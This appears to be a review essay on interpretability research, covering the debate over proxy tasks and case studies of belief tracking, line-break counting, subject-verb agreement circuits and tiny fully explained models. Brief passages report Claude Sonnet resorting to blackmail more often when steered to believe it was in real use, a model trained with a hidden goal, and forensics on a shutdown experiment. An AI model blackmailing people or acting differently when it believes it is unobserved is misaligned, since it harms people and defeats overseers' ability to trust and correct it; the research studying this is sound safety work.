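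*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answers the DeepMind team by arguing that researchers should ask what thinking is, even if the answer has no use. Bau's example is Galileo's telescope. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were making lenses for spectacles, and in 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope. He showed the Venetian Senate distant ships through it, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives us a similar opportunity because it is the first example of intelligence that we can take apart.

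A reader of Bau's essay objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been thinking about whether the Earth goes round the Sun and hoped the telescope would help to settle it. Bau agreed and revised the essay to say more about this. The corrected story is more useful for judging case studies. Wang and colleagues also had a larger question, whether anyone could explain a real language model's behaviour at all, and a new study of another sentence template would need a larger question too.

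### Exploring first and testing later

Jack Lindsey's experience gives some reason to doubt that researchers should choose a proxy task at the start. According to the Google DeepMind post, he finds objective tasks useful for checking a finding at the end, but not especially helpful along the way. His team starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever methods seem promising until it understands what is going on.

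The Sonnet result, the DeepMind team's main example of pragmatic research, began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Sonnet resorted to blackmail more often. Aiming for that outcome would have been a mistake, since researchers who searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail might simply have found one that causes blackmail directly. They needed to make sure the vector suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, then see how its behaviour changed. Even this intermediate task wasn't enough to guide the research, because several vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail.

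Another project that Lindsey supervised started by asking what "the Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays, is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this character. They needed this direction before they could set a practical test, such as whether strengthening it makes the model harder to trick into breaking its rules.

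The DeepMind team accepts that this approach has worked very well for Lindsey, but doubts that most researchers should copy it. His team can study new frontier models before almost anyone else, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting wherever it looks. It also has unusually good judgement about what to pursue. Someone exploring GPT-2 small doesn't have the first advantage, and researchers can't easily tell whether they have the second.

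### When the proxy becomes the goal

Proxy tasks can mislead researchers too. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the DeepMind team's change of direction, warns that the more researchers optimize a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie.

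Tasks designed to test understanding have this problem too. In one experiment that the team admires, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to discover it. But the investigators had access to a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so a sophisticated text search could solve part of the problem, and success didn't necessarily mean that anyone understood the model.

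Yogesh's broader criticism, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is that the pragmatic approach judges methods that use a model's internals on the same tasks as methods that only look at its behaviour, even though using internals takes more resources. The research that beats the behavioural methods survives, but it may not be the research that explains the most. Yogesh thinks that the practical score eventually replaces understanding as the goal, and that researchers should commit to one or the other.

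One of his examples is the natural language autoencoder, a method from Anthropic that translates a model's activations into ordinary text. Yogesh objects that readers can't trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that the text may describe thoughts the model never had. A case study takes much longer, but it shows which components carry the information and which experiments support that claim.

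His advice to choose one side goes too far. A practical task can expose a false explanation, as it did with the prediction about classifiers built from autoencoder features. Practical tasks become a problem when they are the only reason for doing or funding research, because researchers and funders will then always choose an easier method that works over a correct explanation with no immediate use.

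### Has anyone changed their mind?

The DeepMind team still held its position in July 2026, when Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that it continued to measure progress with proxy tasks. They also report that the team's earlier attempts to apply sparse autoencoders to practical problems had mostly negative results. The team has since helped to build probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, into the systems that protect Gemini against misuse. It has also released a new collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for outside researchers, so it hasn't entirely abandoned these more elaborate tools. Shah and Farquhar have the impression that the change of strategy strongly influenced the rest of the field.

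Anthropic describes a similar change in its own interpretability research, from mapping mechanisms to applying its methods to real models. According to *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), by April 2026 Lindsey was leading a "psych team" at Anthropic that investigates how language models think.

Both companies still study particular behaviours in detail. Shah and Farquhar describe model forensics, in which researchers take one suspicious action and try to find out whether the model had a harmful intention. The shutdown experiment is an example. Like Wang and colleagues, these researchers test explanations of a single behaviour one at a time, but they choose the behaviour because it might be dangerous, and they look for a circuit only if simpler methods fail.

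## Are new case studies still finding things that automated methods miss?

The best recent case studies include some findings that ranking components would not have produced, because someone had to guess what information the model was carrying and design an experiment to check. These studies still rely on algorithms for much of the searching, and most examine models larger than GPT-2 small. Weaker studies repeat the 2022 procedure on another kind of sentence and add little.

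### What does Carla think is in the cup?

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories about two characters who each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills his with beer, and then Carla fills hers with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character couldn't have seen it being filled. The researchers ran their main experiments on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated them on a smaller Qwen model and a 405-billion-parameter Llama.

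The model labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second in the story. It copies the labels for the character and container to the drink's token, where they work like an address. When a question mentions Carla and her container, the same labels reach the final token, where they work like a pointer. Attention heads match the pointer to the address and retrieve the drink's own label, "second". Another lookup then uses this label to find the second drink and copy the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these lookups a lookback.

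To test this, they wrote a second story with the characters and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks. The answer to the same question was now "tea", the first drink mentioned. They patched the final token's activation from the second story into the first. The model should answer "tea" if the activation carried the word itself, and "beer", the first drink in the original story, if it carried only the label "first". "Beer" is the wrong answer for both stories.

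Both results occurred, at different layers. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to the new drink in all 80 test cases, while patching between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer". This is strong evidence for the pointer, because "beer" is wrong for both stories and it is hard to think of another explanation that predicts it.

A third lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Patching that sentence alone changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, only patching both together worked, as we would expect if a pointer in one place has to match an address in the other. The researchers couldn't determine what this lookback retrieves, because the stories have only two characters and several possibilities would look the same.

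The study began with an automated patching sweep, which can find where information about the drink travels but can't distinguish a word from a pointer to it. To do that, the researchers had to write out a possible algorithm and then invent stories for which it made an unusual prediction. A standard attribution graph would also have missed the lookups, because it takes the attention patterns as given.

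Parts of the idea were already known. The S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit also pass on positions, and earlier researchers had described the labels for order. The study added a complete sequence of lookups in a much larger model, on a task where the model has to keep track of who knows what. The researchers also found the mechanism in a separate collection of belief stories. However, they tested only stories that the model answered correctly, so the study doesn't explain the model's mistakes.

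### Where does the line end?

Many documents have a maximum line width, and a language model that continues one has to predict when the next line break will come. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" makes 46, so the word fits, but a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to learn the length of each token and keep a running total.

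The researchers first tried patching activations and training probes on them, but made little progress. They later realized that their probes targeted quantities the model didn't represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current position and the line width. An attribution graph, which is produced automatically, made the close reading possible by revealing more useful quantities: the current character count, the line width, the number of characters remaining and the length of the planned next word.

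Ten features represent the character count, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The researchers averaged the model's activations for every count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve, which is a type of manifold (a smooth curve or surface). Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. The curve is a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would require too many dimensions, and putting all the counts on a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

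A standard test could easily have missed the curve. A linear probe predicted the character count very accurately (R² = 0.985). This showed that the model represents the count but didn't reveal the shape of the representation, so the result could be mistaken for evidence that the model stores the count along a line.

Attention heads use the shape to compare the current count with the line width, which has its own curve. Some heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a particular offset. Such a head attends strongly when the difference between the width and the count is within a certain range. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of the space left. The model then represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

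To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for the real count with the average for another count:

a(new) = a(original) − μ(original count) + μ(new count)

Here a is an activation and μ is the average activation for a given count. Making this change only within the six dimensions changed when the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions did much more damage when the next token was a line break than when it was anything else. The researchers also used their explanation to find "visual illusions", sequences of characters that interfere with the counting heads and disrupt the model's estimate of its position.

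The attribution graph supplied the main steps, but the researchers had to work out the curves and how the heads rotate them. They say this kind of analysis takes a lot of researcher time and would be harder for a concept that isn't a number, because nobody would know in advance how to arrange its values.

Other researchers have built on the result. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fine-tuned a model to make its character counts follow an idealized helix. This improved line breaking, leaving an error of 7.3 characters, but ordinary fine-tuning on the task was simpler and left an error of 4.6.

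### How agreement changes during training

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked how models learn subject-verb agreement. To complete "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to detect whether the subject is plural and carry that information past "cabinet". They studied checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-1B and ten smaller Pythia models, which were trained from different random initial weights.

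All the models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but their circuits kept changing. The table gives results for Pythia-1B. The second column estimates how many of the highest-ranked neurons at the subject it takes to control at least half of the agreement effect. The percentages measure how much of the effect each attention head controls:

| Training step | Neurons needed | Head 15.7 | Head 13.7 |
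|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 67% |

The number of neurons fell sharply, then rose a little, while head 13.7 gradually took over from head 15.7. Many of the same neurons stayed important but began to send their information through the new head. Accuracy fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end, so the smaller circuit didn't make the model better at the task.

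Six of the ten smaller models also ended up with a different leading head. One of them had a sudden setback during training, and none of the 12 neurons it had relied on at step 50,000 were among the 30 it needed at the end. Its agreement performance didn't drop, so behavioural tests alone would not have revealed the change.

Yao and colleagues then built a circuit for the final Pythia-1B model with only 18 neurons and head 13.7. They scored it in two ways:

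necessity = (g − g(ablated)) / g

sufficiency = (g − g(swapped)) / (g − g(other))

Here g is how strongly the model prefers the matching verb, measured as a difference in log probability. For g(ablated), the circuit's activations are averages, and for g(swapped), they come from the same sentence with the subject's number changed. The last term, g(other), is the preference for the original verb when the model reads that changed sentence. The results were:

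necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 ≈ 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 83%

Ten of the neurons respond to plural subjects. The other eight act where the model predicts the verb, some supporting the right form and some opposing it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the circuit scored 73% for necessity and 82% for sufficiency, so it isn't specific to the templates. But it failed when the researchers added an adverb just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often".

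The researchers chose some of the candidate neurons by hand and acknowledge making several judgement calls. Yet all 18 neurons in the circuit were among the top 35 in each of three automated rankings, so an algorithm would have found them all, along with 17 others. People still had to remove the less useful neurons and work out what the rest did.

The most interesting finding is that the circuit keeps changing after the model has learned the task, and it also came mainly from running automated measurements on many saved copies of the model. Tigges and colleagues had already seen attention heads exchange roles during training. This study added that individual neurons change routes and that fewer of them are needed. The researchers contributed more by choosing a good question than by reading the circuit closely.

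The circuit also leaves out the first MLP, because ablating it damaged the model's predictions too severely. Yao and colleagues suggest that this layer may determine whether the subject is plural. If so, the circuit explains how the model carries and uses that information, but not where it comes from.

### A circuit that didn't explain much

Subject–verb agreement is also the topic of a much less successful study. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, closely followed the IOI study's approach, with a limit of 80 hours for the whole project. He patched each attention head in GPT-2 small to measure its effect, then added heads to the circuit one at a time, starting with those that had the largest effects. The basic prompts had one named subject, as in "Alice walks". He then expanded the circuit for other kinds of prompt:

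| Prompts | Heads in circuit | Circuit accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12 | 65% | 70% |
| Plural subject | 23 | 53% | 88% |
| Negation | 29 | 53% | 91% |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 82% | 93% |
| All complications together | 125 | 80% | 100% |

The 12-head circuit nearly matches the model on the basic prompts, but those prompts all have singular subjects. A circuit that always scored "walks" above "walk" would get them all right without detecting whether the subject was singular or plural. On plural subjects, the expanded circuit did little better than guessing. The largest circuit includes 125 of the model's 144 heads, so it hardly narrows down where the computation happens.

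Africa acknowledges that his greedy search can miss heads that are useful only in combination, and that he left out the MLPs entirely. That may be a serious omission, since Hanna and colleagues had found that a connection into the first MLP was essential for agreement in the same model. He also labelled the heads from their attention patterns on a few sentences about Alice and Bob. Many heads attended to "Alice", but that was also the first token, and he accepts that these heads may have had nothing to do with agreement.

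ACDC could have done most of this search, as he suggests himself. The study is a useful warning about testing a circuit on prompts that all share one kind of answer, but it doesn't identify a new mechanism or reliably confirm a known one.

### When the automated answer looks convincing

Automated methods can also produce a plausible explanation that turns out to be wrong. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI sentences and looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active when it failed. The best match out of 24,576 features had an automated label about cryptographic keys.

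This feature was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about keys, but on only 19 of the other 255. An obvious explanation is that the model confused house keys with encryption keys, which interfered with finding the right name.

Further tests did not support the explanation. If it were correct, removing the feature should have raised accuracy on the sentences about keys, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with five random sets of sentences, the model always did badly on keys, but this feature ranked first in only one set. Predicting failures from the 100 best features was also no more accurate than predicting them from the original activations.

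The object's effect seems real, and it fits with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the object influences some of GPT-2's IOI errors. But the two studies count errors differently. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the right name to be the first word the model produced, so a sensible continuation such as "gave the keys to the" would count as a failure. Someone has to read the model's answers to find out whether it is confusing the two names.

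Automated systems can do some of this checking. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes AI agents that propose competing explanations for a feature, write prompts to test them and revise the explanations. The revised explanations were better than those written in a single attempt. As language models improve, agents like these may become able to design experiments like the one with beer and tea, so this part of the work may not always need a person.

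### Can anyone fully explain a tiny model?

All the language model studies above leave part of the mechanism unexplained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, wanted to know how far researchers could get with models small enough to explain completely. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

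ARC says an explanation should let us calculate the model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running the model on examples. A full explanation also can't be just a long list of facts about the weights. ARC measures in bits how much the explanation takes as given, and compares this with how much training had to narrow down the possible models.

The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters and receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The difference between its two output scores is

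Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, any difference between a₀ and a₁ pushes the answer in the right direction. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, which gives an error rate of

1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes 40 bits: 14 for checks on the weights, 4 for comparing a₀ and a₁ in the first four regions, and 22 for their near-equality in the other two. Training plausibly had to select about that many bits, so ARC considers this model fully explained.

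The same approach more or less works for a model with 32 parameters, but not for one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what several of this model's 16 neurons do. Some calculate the largest number so far with one position left out, which gives the second-largest when that position holds the largest. ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate model by hand. But most of the trained model's other neurons are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match them to parts of the handmade one.

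Volunteers have since made some progress on the 432-parameter model. One could predict the activity of four neurons well from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the model's internal state follows a spiral, which the model uses to determine the position. Neither volunteer had yet turned these insights into the accuracy estimate that ARC asked for.

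ARC's later paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates a network's average output more accurately than running it on random inputs. But these networks have random weights, so they have no learned mechanism to explain. ARC calls the result an early step.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a whole language model by hand, since even a few hundred parameters are too many under ARC's definition. It matters less for researchers with a narrower goal. For example, Prakash and colleagues could predict that a model would answer "beer" without being able to calculate the model's accuracy from its 70 billion parameters.

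### Why some studies taught more than others

The belief-tracking and line-break studies were the most informative because they explained what information the model used and how. The verb-conjugation study was mainly a search for the heads that mattered, which software can now do quickly. Its descriptions of those heads came from looking at attention patterns, and no experiment tested whether they were correct.

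Choosing a task that the model does well also seems to help. Gurnee and colleagues suspect they found such a clear mechanism because line breaking is natural for language models and Haiku is good at it. GPT-2 small got only 70% of the basic verb prompts right, so there may not have been a reliable mechanism to find. Failures are still worth studying, but researchers need to know what the model normally does before they can explain why it sometimes goes wrong.

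These studies are among the best of their kind, so a typical new case study may well teach us less. They also suggest that researchers now do a smaller share of the work by hand. Algorithms found the important features for line breaking and nearly all the neurons for agreement. People contributed most by noticing an unexpected structure or designing an experiment that could separate two explanations.
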